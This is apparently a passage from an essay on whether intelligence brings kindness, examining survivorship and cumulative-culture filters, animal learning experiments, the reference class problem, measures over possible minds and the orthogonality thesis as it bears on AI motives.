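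If reaching human-level intelligence was a hard step, the growth of human cooperation on the same short branch was probably not a second one. This rules out only extreme rarity. A drive that appeared in 5 percent of intelligent lineages would be uncommon but far from a hard step, so the timing can't distinguish a frequency of 5 percent from one of 95 percent.

### Species that destroy themselves

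Observers also have to last long enough to make their observations. If aggressive species tend to wipe themselves out, those that survive for thousands of years after inventing powerful weapons will be mostly peaceful, whatever proportion of species was peaceful at the start.

Suppose half of all species that invent such weapons are peaceful and half are aggressive. Each peaceful species has a 1 percent chance of destroying itself in each century, and each aggressive species has a 10 percent chance.

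| Time since inventing the weapons | Peaceful species surviving | Aggressive species surviving | Peaceful share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 99% | 92% | 52% |
| 1,000 years | 90% | 35% | 72% |
| 5,000 years | 60% | 0.5% | 99% |

A survey of species 5,000 years after they invented nuclear weapons would find almost only peaceful ones, because nearly all the others would have destroyed themselves. Humans have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, so this selection has barely started to affect them. It could seriously mislead someone who learned about minds from very old civilisations, but it does little to bias inferences from humans.

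An earlier version of the filter could have acted on our ancestors, who had to avoid extinction for millions of years before bombs were invented. The evidence that aggression leads to extinction is weaker in this case, since cannibalistic octopuses and squid have survived.

Researchers on extinction risk have argued about a similar problem. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes that observers can't find in their own past because no observers would have survived them. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had earlier considered the possibility that a typical region of space is sterilised every 1,000 years, as Teruji Thomas recounts in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Survivors would still find themselves in a lucky region, so a safe past alone would not show that the region was safe. Thomas disputes that the shadow biases estimates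 of risk. On the invented figures for weapons, the disagreement hardly matters for humans. Surviving 80 years is only about 1.08 times as probable for a peaceful species as for an aggressive one, so even if survival is admissible evidence that humans are peaceful, it is very weak evidence.

Surviving also requires peace, but a species can keep the peace without a prosocial drive. Two nuclear powers may avoid war for centuries because each fears retaliation, and a selfish species that was cautious enough would outlast a generous one that was careless about laboratory safety.

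## Cumulative culture as a filter on which intelligent minds are observed

Anyone who asks whether intelligence brings kindness relies on knowledge that no individual could have built up alone. They can read, and they know that species descend from common ancestors and that crows can solve problems, because other people worked these things out over many generations and passed them on. If such cumulative culture arises mainly in lineages whose members care for one another, it acts as a filter that makes caring minds more likely than uncaring ones to be among those observed.

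### The ratchet

Many animals learn from one another, but their traditions rarely grow more complex. Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" in 1993 to explain how human culture differs from animal traditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the process as a ratchet, a wheel that turns in only one direction. One person improves a fish hook, others copy it, and the next person to improve it starts from that version.

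Culture accumulates less knowledge when copying is poor. Suppose each generation learns a fraction f of what the previous one knew and adds one unit of its own. Knowledge then levels off at 1/(1 − f) units, which is 2 units when f is 50 percent, 10 when it is 90 percent, and 100 when it is 99 percent. Lewis and Laland (2012) drew the same general conclusion from a formal model in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*.

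Cumulative culture is also hard to start. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued that the ability to copy complex skills brings little benefit while it is rare, because nobody nearby has a complex skill to copy. This would explain why simple traditions are common among animals but cumulative culture is rare.

Population size also matters, because a large population produces more new ideas, gives learners more experts to copy, and is less likely to lose a skill when a few experts die. Joseph Henrich used this reasoning in 2004 to explain why people in Tasmania lost some of their complex tools. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies and found that those with more people tended to have more kinds of tools. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds, while Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71. The trend is loose, since the Trobriand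 Islands had more people than Tikopia but fewer kinds. The ten societies also had related seafaring ancestors, so they amount to fewer than ten independent cases.

### From the ratchet to the filter

The argument for the filter is that science needs cumulative culture, because nobody could get from bare observation to the theory of evolution in one lifetime. Cumulative culture needs accurate copying. To copy a difficult skill accurately, a learner has to spend a long time near someone who has it, and that person must at least tolerate the learner and may have to teach. If the members of a lineage drive one another away, most of their discoveries will be lost when the discoverers die, however clever they were.

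An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Of 1,000 equally intelligent lineages, 300 have prosocial drives. Cumulative culture arises in 10 percent of those 300 and in 0.1 percent of the others.

| | Prosocial lineages | Other lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent lineages | 300 | 700 |
| Chance that cumulative culture arises | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected number with cumulative culture | 30 | 0.7 |

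About 98 percent of the lineages expected to have cumulative culture are prosocial (30 of 30.7). Intelligence doesn't explain this, since all 1,000 lineages are equally intelligent. A scholar in one of the 30 who looked only at species that had produced scholars would find that almost all of them were both intelligent and prosocial, and would be wrong to expect the other 969 to be mostly prosocial too.

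The result depends on how much harder it is for uncaring lineages to build up culture. If their chance of doing so were 1 percent, the prosocial share would be 81 percent. At 5 percent it would be 46 percent, and at 10 percent the filter would disappear and the share would stay at 30 percent. Nobody has measured these chances, because only one known lineage has produced scientists.

The filter acts only on the lineage that asks the question, so it can't explain why crows or elephants help one another.

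### Children, chimpanzees and capuchins at a puzzle box

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, gave groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys the same kind of puzzle box, which had three stages, each building on the one before. Sliding a door released a poor reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further to release a better one, and turning a dial let it slide further still to release the best. The animals received carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children increasingly attractive stickers. Two individuals could work at the box at once.

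| | Individuals | Time with the box | Stopped at stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 35 | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 hours | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchins | 22, then 18 a year later | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

The researchers trained one female in each of four more groups of chimpanzees to solve all three stages. The other chimpanzees in those groups did little better than the untrained groups.

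Dean and colleagues compared eight explanations for the gap. They found no support for four: that thieves discouraged the solvers, that dominant animals monopolised the box, that nobody watched low-ranking inventors, or that animals settled for the easiest reward. The other four concerned teaching, language, imitation and prosociality. They counted 23 clear cases of teaching, all by children and all in words, such as "push that button there". Children also gave away 215 of the rewards they won. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave away any food, and chimpanzee mothers took food from their young more often than the young took it from them.

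Children who received more help got further. Of the 15 who reached the last stage, 9 had received teaching and 11 had received gifts, and all had benefited from teaching, gifts or imitation. Of the eight who solved nothing, seven had none of this help. Dean and colleagues argue that a child's own talent can't explain why those who received teaching and gifts got further, since both came from other children.

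That reply does not rule out differences between groups. A group with several good solvers has more stickers to give away and more solutions to copy, so its members would receive more gifts and also get further in the puzzle, even though a sticker does not show anyone how to turn a dial. Dean and colleagues interpret the gifts as a sign that the giver understood that others had the same goal, but this does not show that generosity drives the ratchet. The comparison between species is also uneven, because a chimpanzee that gives away a grape loses food and a child who gives away a sticker does not.

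The chimpanzee researcher Victoria Horner thinks cumulative culture is extremely rare in species other than humans, but that the data do not show it to be totally absent in chimpanzees. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, she says that chimpanzees can imitate and behave prosocially, and that there are hints of teaching when they crack nuts.

### A simulation of learning and brain size

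We can't tell from living species which lineages would develop cumulative culture if evolution ran many times. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues explored this question in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), using the model that led Basava and colleagues to their asocial brain hypothesis. The simulation began with 50 groups of 10 individuals, which inherited a brain size and a tendency to learn either alone or from others. Knowledge offset the disadvantages of a bigger brain and let the group grow. An individual that learned alone was limited by its own brain. One that copied another was also limited by how much the other knew and how much of that knowledge survived the copying. Each run lasted 200,000 generations, equivalent to 5 to 6 million years of human generations.

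The researchers counted a population as having cumulative culture if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1 percent chance of reaching the average level of knowledge alone. Few populations met this criterion, but they warn that the proportions reflect the conditions they chose to simulate.

Cumulative culture needed near-perfect copying if the population started out learning alone, but only 85 percent accuracy if individuals already copied one another. It also needed ancestors who were good at learning alone, since copiers need something to copy, and an environment where knowledge was useful enough to outweigh the disadvantages of a large brain.

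The last condition concerned reproductive skew, or how unequally individuals reproduce. When the most knowledgeable had nearly all the offspring, the population soon consisted of similar, large-brained individuals that learned alone, and it often died out. When everyone had the same chance of reproducing, selection for knowledge was too weak. Culture took off most often when skew was slightly above zero, as in mostly monogamous species or species that raise their young together.

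These results support part of the argument for the filter. Big-brained lineages can evolve without cumulative culture, and such lineages would never produce a scientist. The cephalopods that Basava and colleagues studied are plausible examples. The breeding systems that favoured culture in the simulation resemble those of the primates that gave the most food to companions in Burkart and colleagues' tests, which is some reason to expect culture and generosity in the same lineages.

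In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, individuals have no feelings about one another. They copy whoever knows most, whether or not that individual is willing to be copied. A single number, the accuracy of copying, represents teaching, tolerance, imitation and an understanding of other minds. The simulation shows that accuracy matters, but not whether it comes from kindness or from skill at copying.

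### Skills that animals copy but do not invent

Two experiments from 2024 are evidence against researchers' earlier view that only humans can learn from others what they could not have worked out alone. They also suggest that such learning needs very little goodwill.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues describe a box that a bee could open only by pushing a blue tab out of the way and then pushing a red one to expose sugar solution. Two colonies had the closed boxes for 12 days and a third for 24, but no bee opened one. Even bees being trained as demonstrators would not push the blue tab until the researchers added a temporary reward for that step. The team then paired trained bees with untrained ones, and 5 of the 15 untrained bees learned to open the box without receiving a reward for the first step.

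The demonstrator bees were just feeding themselves, and an observer needed only a companion that did not chase it off. The bees that learned had followed their demonstrators at the box for about 1,150 seconds on average, compared with about 620 for the others, though the difference was just short of statistically significant.

In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a machine that dispensed peanuts. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and let the drawer close. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and over the next two months 14 others learned, each after watching at least nine successes. The researchers estimated that every success a chimpanzee saw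 raised its learning rate by at least 46 percent of its rate of learning alone. One female saw 406 successes but never solved the task.

In both experiments, humans invented the solution and taught it to the first animal. The bees and chimpanzees then passed on the skill but did not improve it. As evidence of improvement, Bridges and colleagues cite homing pigeons that found shorter routes when experimenters kept replacing one member of each pair, although a single pigeon could in theory have found the same route. According to *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*, Christophe Boesch argues from decades of fieldwork that wild chimpanzees built up their techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey and termites in stages. Nobody recorded the stages, so he infers them from differences between communities.

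Some of what limits cumulative culture in chimpanzees may have little to do with how they treat one another. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* reports experiments in which chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get a food token out of a box, then watched a companion use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched at first, but most did once the researchers made the old method much less efficient. A species that sticks to familiar methods like this would improve its tools slowly even if its members were generous teachers. Dean and colleagues found no such conservatism in their puzzle-box experiment, so its importance is uncertain.

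### Open-ended culture

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Morgan and Feldman go further and deny that accumulation or accurate copying sets humans apart. In ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan cites humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time. Morgan and Feldman suggest that human culture is distinctive because the kinds of thing it can vary seem unlimited. People elaborate boats, laws and mathematics as well as songs.

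This changes what the filter would select for. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science links open-ended culture to setting new goals, combining known parts in new ways and reasoning by analogy. These are all cognitive abilities that an unkind mind could have.

Whether the filter still favors prosocial lineages depends on whether these abilities replace the social requirements or add to them. Suppose that culture becomes open-ended in only 1 percent of the lineages that have cumulative culture, whether they are prosocial or not. In the 1,000-lineage example, the expected number of lineages that produce observers falls from 30 to 0.3 among prosocial lineages and from 0.7 to 0.007 among the others. The prosocial share stays at 98 percent because both numbers shrink by the same factor. If a lineage with the right cognitive abilities could build up knowledge without tolerance or teaching, the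 chance of culture would be the same for both kinds of lineage, and the prosocial share would fall back to 30 percent.

### Tolerance, prestige and selfish reasons to teach

Cumulative culture might require only tolerance. Suppose that all 300 prosocial lineages are tolerant, and so are 200 of the other 700, whose members leave one another in peace but do not care about one another. If culture arises in 10 percent of tolerant lineages and 0.1 percent of the rest, we would expect it in 30 prosocial lineages, 20 tolerant but uncaring ones and 0.5 intolerant ones. Prosocial lineages would then make up 59 percent of those with culture instead of 98 percent, so many observers would come from uncaring lineages.

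Experts can also have selfish reasons to let others learn from them. A skilled hunter may tolerate young men who follow him around if they carry his game and side with him in quarrels. Anthropologists call the standing he gets from his skill prestige, and distinguish it from dominance, which rests on force. A craftsman can charge for an apprenticeship. Parents who teach their own children benefit in evolutionary terms because the children carry their genes.

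Love for one's own children is probably not enough for cumulative culture. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, learning from adults other than one's parents helped it develop, because a child who copies only a parent can't learn better techniques from others in the group. Accumulation therefore seems to require adults who at least tolerate other people's children.

Some cultural accumulation may not need contact between individuals. *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports an experiment in which 700 people, in 70 "microsocieties", built paper planes with different opportunities to learn from one another. Their designs could improve even without some kinds of social information that researchers had assumed were essential. Finished objects can also pass on knowledge, so a solitary animal that found a good tool beside a dead rival could copy and improve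 it without ever meeting the animal that made it.

This works for tools whose construction is obvious from looking at them, such as a simple pot, but it would hardly work for smelting copper, because a finished axe does not show how hot the furnace was. Writing would avoid this problem, since a reader needs no contact with the author, but a species must first invent writing and teach its children to read. The social requirements are therefore probably strictest for the kind of knowledge that leads to science. Even then, they may be only tolerance, trade and schooling, none of which requires a prosocial drive.

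### Whether culture made people kind

The filter assumes that prosocial drives came first and made culture possible. Dean and colleagues seem to take this view when they ask why the "package" of teaching, imitation and generosity evolved. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* notes that this view treats cumulative culture as a consequence of the package rather than its cause. Their experiment can't show which came first, because even a three-year-old has spent years among adults who tell children to share.

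If culture came before prosocial drives, observers would still be a biased sample. Suppose that none of the 1,000 intelligent lineages starts with a prosocial drive, that 10 of them develop cumulative culture, and that culture then makes 9 of those 10 prosocial. An observer would find care in 90 percent of cultural lineages, but only 0.9 percent of all intelligent lineages would have it, because intelligence would not produce care without culture.

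Culture could have changed human motives through shared rules. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account, in which majority coalitions controlled early human bands and imposed rules on everyone for the common good. On this account, people who broke the rules suffered for it, so over many generations selection favoured people with a conscience. Cofnas thinks that only a few very general rules have affected human genes in this way, and he calls all such evolutionary explanations of morality speculative.

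The self-domestication hypothesis, which the anthropologist Brian Hare reviewed in 2017, similarly holds that selection late in human evolution favoured friendliness within the group over aggression, and that better communication and cooperation were by-products. A fox-breeding experiment is a partial test of this idea. From 1959, Dmitri Belyaev and his colleagues in Siberia bred the tamest foxes in each generation. Hare and colleagues later found that cubs from this line could follow a human's pointing gestures about as well as dog puppies, although the breeders had selected only for tameness. So selection for tolerance can improve social skills as a by-product. The experiment does not show that tame animals care more about one another.

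Both accounts suggest that intelligence was not enough to make humans gentle. In Boehm's account, the pressure toward gentleness came from people punishing bullies, so a lineage whose members could not gang up on a bully would lack it. Punishing bullies also takes planned violence, so the process could have produced people who keep the rules and join in punishing others, whether or not they feel much sympathy.

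### Kindness within the group and kindness to strangers

Learning from group members requires peace within the group but not with outsiders. Cofnas gives only one example of a rule that all human societies have enforced since our species began, a prohibition on indiscriminate violence within the group. In Boyd and Richerson's theory, natural selection can act on groups as well as individuals, so a group with cooperative customs could spread at its neighbours' expense, and its members could be generous to one another and ruthless to everyone else.

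The simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues gives some support to this. Lower reproductive skew, which favoured cumulative culture up to a point, also weakened competition between individuals relative to competition between groups. But competition between groups may not have played a large part in human evolution. Muthukrishna and colleagues cite a separate model of brain growth in which human-like brains evolved when 60 percent of the challenges were environmental, 30 percent required cooperation and only 10 percent came from competition between groups.

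If the number of connected people limits how much knowledge a culture can accumulate, then groups that trade, visit and marry across their borders should accumulate more than groups that attack every outsider. The filter would then favour at least occasional peaceful contact between groups, and so some tolerance of strangers. That tolerance probably falls short of a prosocial drive, because a trader can want a stranger's knowledge without wishing the stranger well.

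People sometimes care about strangers for their own sake, and *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces this to a series of accidents. It suggests, as Sutskever does, that empathy came from using one's own brain as a template for predicting others. Family love, romantic love and friendship then blurred into a general goodwill. Universal concern came much later and depended on particular ideas. Aaronson credits education with the abolition of slavery, but this account gives an important role to the Christian belief that God made all human beings. The page says it would be sad but not shocking if only 1 percent of alien species cared about anyone outside their own kind.

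The 1 percent is a guess, and one historical path does not show that others were impossible. But if cumulative culture does not require kindness to strangers, the filter can't account for that kindness in humans. If 10 percent of the 300 prosocial lineages are kind to strangers, and this does not affect whether culture arises, then about 3 of the 30 that develop culture will also be kind to strangers, which is the same 10 percent. Human kindness to strangers is therefore better evidence about intelligent, prosocial lineages than human loyalty to the group is about intelligent lineages in general. But this evidence comes from a single lineage, in which many societies did not show such kindness for much of their history.

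## Which population of minds the evolved sample could represent

A sample can represent one population well and another badly. Eddington's net catches only long fish, so its catch represents the long fish in the lake well but not all the fish. The evolved minds that people have studied might likewise be a fair guide to clever mammals and a poor guide to machines. Nobody can check whether most intelligent minds are kind until someone specifies which minds the claim covers.

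### The reference class problem

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is wondering whether to live in Madeira. Nine out of ten Englishmen come to harm there, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit. Smith belongs to both groups, so his chance of benefiting looks like 10 percent at most or 90 percent, depending on which group his doctor uses to estimate it.

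Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many think it troubles only people who define probability as a frequency, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every account of probability informative enough to guide action. He thinks a probability is always relative to some condition, so "the probability that Smith will benefit" has no value until someone adds a condition such as "given that he is English" or "given that he is consumptive". Smith's doctor must still decide which condition to act on.

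The usual advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This does not help much with a new planning machine. Researchers have good data on classes such as people and crows, but the machine belongs to none of them. It does belong to the class of planning machines, but researchers have measured the motives of few of those, and many learned from human writing.

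The term "reference class" also appears in the Self-Sampling Assumption, where it means the group of observers from which a person is treated as a random draw. Here, the class contains the mind whose motives are in question, and that mind need not be an observer.

### The map of possible minds

The widest candidate population is the set of all possible minds. *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (Sloman, 1984) proposed studying this set as a varied space instead of drawing one line between things with minds and things without. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) includes in that space the animals on Earth, extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people could build.

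*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 description of a map of possible minds. On this map, a tiny circle containing all humans sits inside a slightly larger circle containing all biological life. The rest of the map represents minds in general.

Yampolskiy tries to define the space of possible minds precisely by treating every mind as a computer program. A program is a string of ones and zeros, which can be read as a whole number, so all possible minds could appear on one numbered list. He argues that the list is infinite because a mind whose favourite number is N differs from a copy that prefers N + 1, and so on. The roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived are then a tiny part of the list.

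The favourite-number argument proves less than it seems to. It derives infinitely many minds from one by changing only the favourite number, so they would all be as kind or as cruel as the original.

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* argues that if designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. A claim about every possible mind then has at least that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has some property has at least that many chances to be true. This is a good reason to doubt that "all minds are kind", but the chances are not independent. For example, it is true that every even number is divisible by two, even though that claim has infinitely many chances to be false. The article also acknowledges that some properties might hold for most designs.

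### Two ways of counting

To say that evolved minds are a small or untypical part of the space of possible minds, we need a measure, a rule that gives each group of minds a weight so that all minds together have a weight of 1. If the list of possible minds is infinite, they can't all have the same weight, because the total would be infinite for any positive weight and zero for a weight of zero.

Counting along the list doesn't settle the matter either, because the answer depends on the order. If the whole numbers are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of them are even. If they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, a third are even, although every number still appears exactly once.

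Computer scientists face the same problem when they ask what share of programs eventually halt instead of running forever. One approach is to count all programs of a given length equally. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* does this for a simple machine on which 6 of the 8 possible three-bit programs halt, or 75 percent. Another approach, associated with the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, gives a program of length L a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves its weight.

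The two rules can disagree widely about kindness. Suppose that a programming language has 1,000 programs that count as minds.

| Program length | Prosocial minds | Other minds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 9 | 1 |
| 20 bits | 91 | 899 |

If all 1,000 minds count equally, the prosocial share is 10 percent, or 100 minds. Under Chaitin's weighting, each 10-bit program counts as much as 1,024 of the 20-bit ones. The prosocial minds then have a total weight of 9 × 1,024 + 91 = 9,307 and the others 1 × 1,024 + 899 = 1,923, so the prosocial share is 83 percent. If the two columns were swapped, the prosocial share would be 90 percent with equal counting and 17 percent under Chaitin's weighting.

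Nobody knows which version is more realistic. Bostrom expects an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, to be easier to build, which suggests that the minds short programs produce would mostly be uncaring. But a mind that already models other people might need little extra code to adopt their goals as its own.

The second rule gives each of the 2^L strings of length L a weight of 2^−L, so the weights for each length total 1 and the weights for all lengths add up to infinity. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) argues that Chaitin's sum over halting programs is therefore not the probability of halting under any measure on strings. The standard defence is to allow only languages in which no complete program is the beginning of another. The weights then total at most 1, and Chaitin's sum is the chance that a machine halts if coin tosses supply its program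 bit by bit. This defence works, but it makes the probability depend on the particular machine and how it receives its program.

The choice of language can change the answer even if the counting rule stays the same. Suppose a second language ignores anything after a complete program. Each of the ten short minds can then be followed by any of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, which makes 1,024 different 20-bit programs that behave identically. Counting the 20-bit programs equally gives 9,307 prosocial minds out of 11,230, or 83 percent instead of 10 percent.

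Mathematicians have proved results of this kind about halting. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) points out that one could design a language in which most programs halt, or most run forever, for trivial reasons. It then considers only optimal languages, which can describe anything about as briefly as any other language can. Even in these languages, the fraction of programs up to length n that halt does not approach a limit as n grows.

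Nobody has proved a similar theorem about kindness. But if a property as simple as halting has no natural share among programs, the burden is on anyone who thinks kindness has one. Claims that kind minds are common or rare among possible minds both need a measure over those minds.

A real process for making minds produces some designs far more often than others, and those frequencies supply a measure over possible minds. *Counting arguments and AI*, by the blogger segyges, uses evolution to show how badly a simple count of possibilities can mislead. Evolution modifies what already exists instead of picking each body part at random from all possible ones, so hands and feet have much the same bones, and the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 percent alike. A useful forecast would therefore estimate how often a particular process produces caring minds, and that frequency can differ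 between a planet, a galaxy and a laboratory.

### Minds on Earth

Generalising is easiest within one species. As LessWrong's *Mind design space* notes, people can safely assume that a stranger has ordinary emotions and senses and speaks a language, because the same ancestral pressures shaped all humans.

When researchers generalize from some animal species to others, their sample comes from the population it is supposed to represent. All animals on Earth are mortal, have relatives and depend on scarce energy, and nearly all the clever ones think with neurons, so researchers don't have to extrapolate beyond these conditions. The share of caring species among those tested is harder to generalize, because researchers mostly test social animals, but they can correct for this.

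Suppose researchers test 40 clever species. Of the 36 social species, 27 are caring (75 percent), and of the 4 solitary species, 1 is (25 percent). The raw share is 28 out of 40, or 70 percent. If half of all clever species on Earth are solitary, the corrected share is 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 25 = 50 percent. Pollsters make the same correction when too many older people answer a survey. The 25 percent figure is the least reliable because it rests on four species. Testing more solitary animals would improve it, but extinct ones can't be tested.

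### Minds evolved anywhere

The mix of social and solitary species on other planets is unknown. With the same invented rates, the caring share would be 30 percent if a tenth of clever species there were social, and 70 percent if nine tenths were. Both figures assume that social life has the same effect everywhere. Any mind that natural selection built must come from ancestors that reproduced and competed for resources, so some concern for offspring or kin may be common. Milk, oxytocin and long childhoods are details of life on Earth that may be missing elsewhere.

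*Human Values Are Contingent*, from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how a social species could cooperate without anything like human friendship. If its members were good at mathematics before they began living in large groups, evolution could have given them precise instincts about kinship. They would then treat someone who shares 50 percent of their genetic provenance very differently from someone who shares 12.5 percent. By Hamilton's rule, they would help the second only if the benefit were more than eight times the cost. They would ally with non-relatives by explicit agreement, without coming to feel for them as family. Another possibility is a species organised like an ant colony, whose members are so closely related that they never need a general sense of friendship.

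Yudkowsky and Soares are not sure how often kindness of any sort would turn up among evolved aliens. They are more pessimistic about concern for other species, and their guess of 1 percent refers to that. The two judgments are compatible, since members of a species could be devoted to their friends and care nothing for other species.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that aliens will arrive at many of the same ideas as we do, because all problem-solvers face limits on space, time and materials. He based this partly on an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow, described in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985). They listed the simplest Turing machines (minimal computers defined by a few rules) and ran the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all kept adding one symbol to a string,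 which is a form of counting. Minsky concluded that any mind that searches through simple processes will find arithmetic long before it finds an alternative.

This is a good reason to expect aliens to be able to count. It is doubtful that the same reasoning extends to kindness, because Minsky assumes cooperation when he says that we could converse with aliens "provided they are motivated to cooperate". His list of what intelligent aliens would need includes subgoals, memories and planning. The item closest to a motive is self-awareness, which provides for the problem-solver's own welfare. He also calls his arguments very weak, and says they may apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when beings still worry about survival and control of their surroundings.

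### Minds shaped by selection among rivals

Selection can act on programs as well as organisms. A programmer can run thousands of variants of a program and copy the best, much as a breeder selects dogs. Any such process favours whatever gets a variant copied, so traits that help a mind get selected should be common in this population, as they are on Earth.

Several conditions behind animal kindness can be absent in software, which need not have a childhood or rivals of similar strength. Its relatives can also be exact copies, for which r, the relatedness term in Hamilton's rule, is 1. A copy that gives up one unit of running time to give another copy 1.1 units therefore satisfies the rule, whereas a full sibling would need to gain more than 2. Selection among families of copies could produce complete devotion within a family and, since r is close to zero between unrelated families, no concern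 outside it. Someone who knew only animals would underestimate the devotion within families and perhaps overestimate the concern for outsiders.

The result also depends on who selects. If a company keeps the versions of a chatbot that customers find friendly, friendly behaviour will spread, whether or not a prosocial drive causes it. Breeders likewise chose tame foxes for how they behaved towards people.

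Most training of current AI systems falls outside this population. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside one network to reduce its errors, without requiring competition between networks. Companies do apply selection when they choose which trained models to develop further.

### All possible minds

In the widest population, only features that follow from logic or physics are certain to carry over from evolved minds. Yudkowsky and Soares compare minds to arms to show how many other features could be missing. Someone who had studied only biological arms might expect a robot arm to need soft skin to bend and a blood-like fluid to bring it power. Human arms have both mostly because of what evolution can easily produce, and a metal arm with an electric motor works without either.

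Yudkowsky and Soares trace empathy to people using their own brains to predict one another. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain, so it cannot work out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It has to learn a model of people from scratch, and that model can be accurate without the AI sharing the feelings it describes. They therefore think universal kindness is much more likely to be found in an alien society than to appear spontaneously in an AI.

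The argument is strongest against the idea that machines would become kind by the route humans took, but it does not rule out other routes. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, lists several. Modelling social behaviour might turn out to be impossible, or much harder, without some genuine sense of social responsibility. Copying evolved brains might be the easiest way to build an AI, in which case the copies would inherit evolved motives. Most importantly, nearly all developers want their systems to be compatible with human life, and they may succeed. The post claims only that these routes are plausible.

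Another response is that few possible minds could ever exist. Anders Sandberg has studied how physics would constrain a planet-sized computer. If its parts are close together, waste heat is hard to remove, and if they are spread out, signals take too long to cross it. He adds "software limits", such as the difficulty of writing correct programs. Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, similarly assumes that even powerful minds face trade-offs, so a mind that excels at one thing is worse at others. Yampolskiy notes that a mind with unlimited computing power could solve any problem by trying every answer, but real minds need shortcuts.

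These limits make real minds more alike in some ways, but they change the share of caring minds only if they exclude caring and uncaring minds at different rates. Suppose that 1 percent of possible minds are caring. If physics rules out 999 of every 1,000 minds regardless of motive, the share is still 1 percent. If it rules out 999 of every 1,000 uncaring minds but only 9 of every 10 caring ones, the share rises to about 50 percent. Heat and signal delay seem to exclude caring and uncaring minds at the same rate, because neither depends on a mind's motives. Physical limits would favor caring minds only if caring reduced the computation needed for some task, such as predicting other people, and did so in machines as well as apes.

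### What can exist and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that certain combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, so it doesn't require a measure over possible minds. Even a strong correlation between intelligence and kindness would be compatible with it, because a single exception would confirm it.

Evolved species could count against the thesis only if every clever species observed were caring, and then only slightly. If a law made every clever mind caring, a hundred independent clever species would certainly all be caring. If 1 percent of clever minds were not caring, there would still be a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) that all hundred were, so the likelihood ratio is 2.7. If shared ancestry reduces the hundred species to two independent cases, the ratio is 1.02. A proof that intelligence requires kindness would refute the thesis, but counting species cannot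 provide one.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that if all known intelligence comes from evolution on Earth, intelligence from another source might have quite different motives. It also raises the possibility that only evolution, or a close imitation of it, can produce intelligence, in which case any intelligence might come with evolved motives. Existing AI systems make the second possibility less likely, since gradient descent has produced considerable problem-solving ability without closely imitating natural selection. They are less informative about motives, because so much of their training material came from people.

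Forecasts about actual minds need probabilities, so a correlation among evolved minds can matter to them. How much weight it should get depends on how closely we expect the process that produces the next capable mind to resemble evolution. Knowing that an uncaring superintelligence is possible does not help us estimate how likely one is.

The post accuses some effective altruists of treating the thesis as if it did. In one small poll, 14 of 16 respondents took it to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals, but in a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The post also cites a comment by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asking why, without a specific reason, anyone should expect AI to land in an extremely tiny section of an enormous space of goals.

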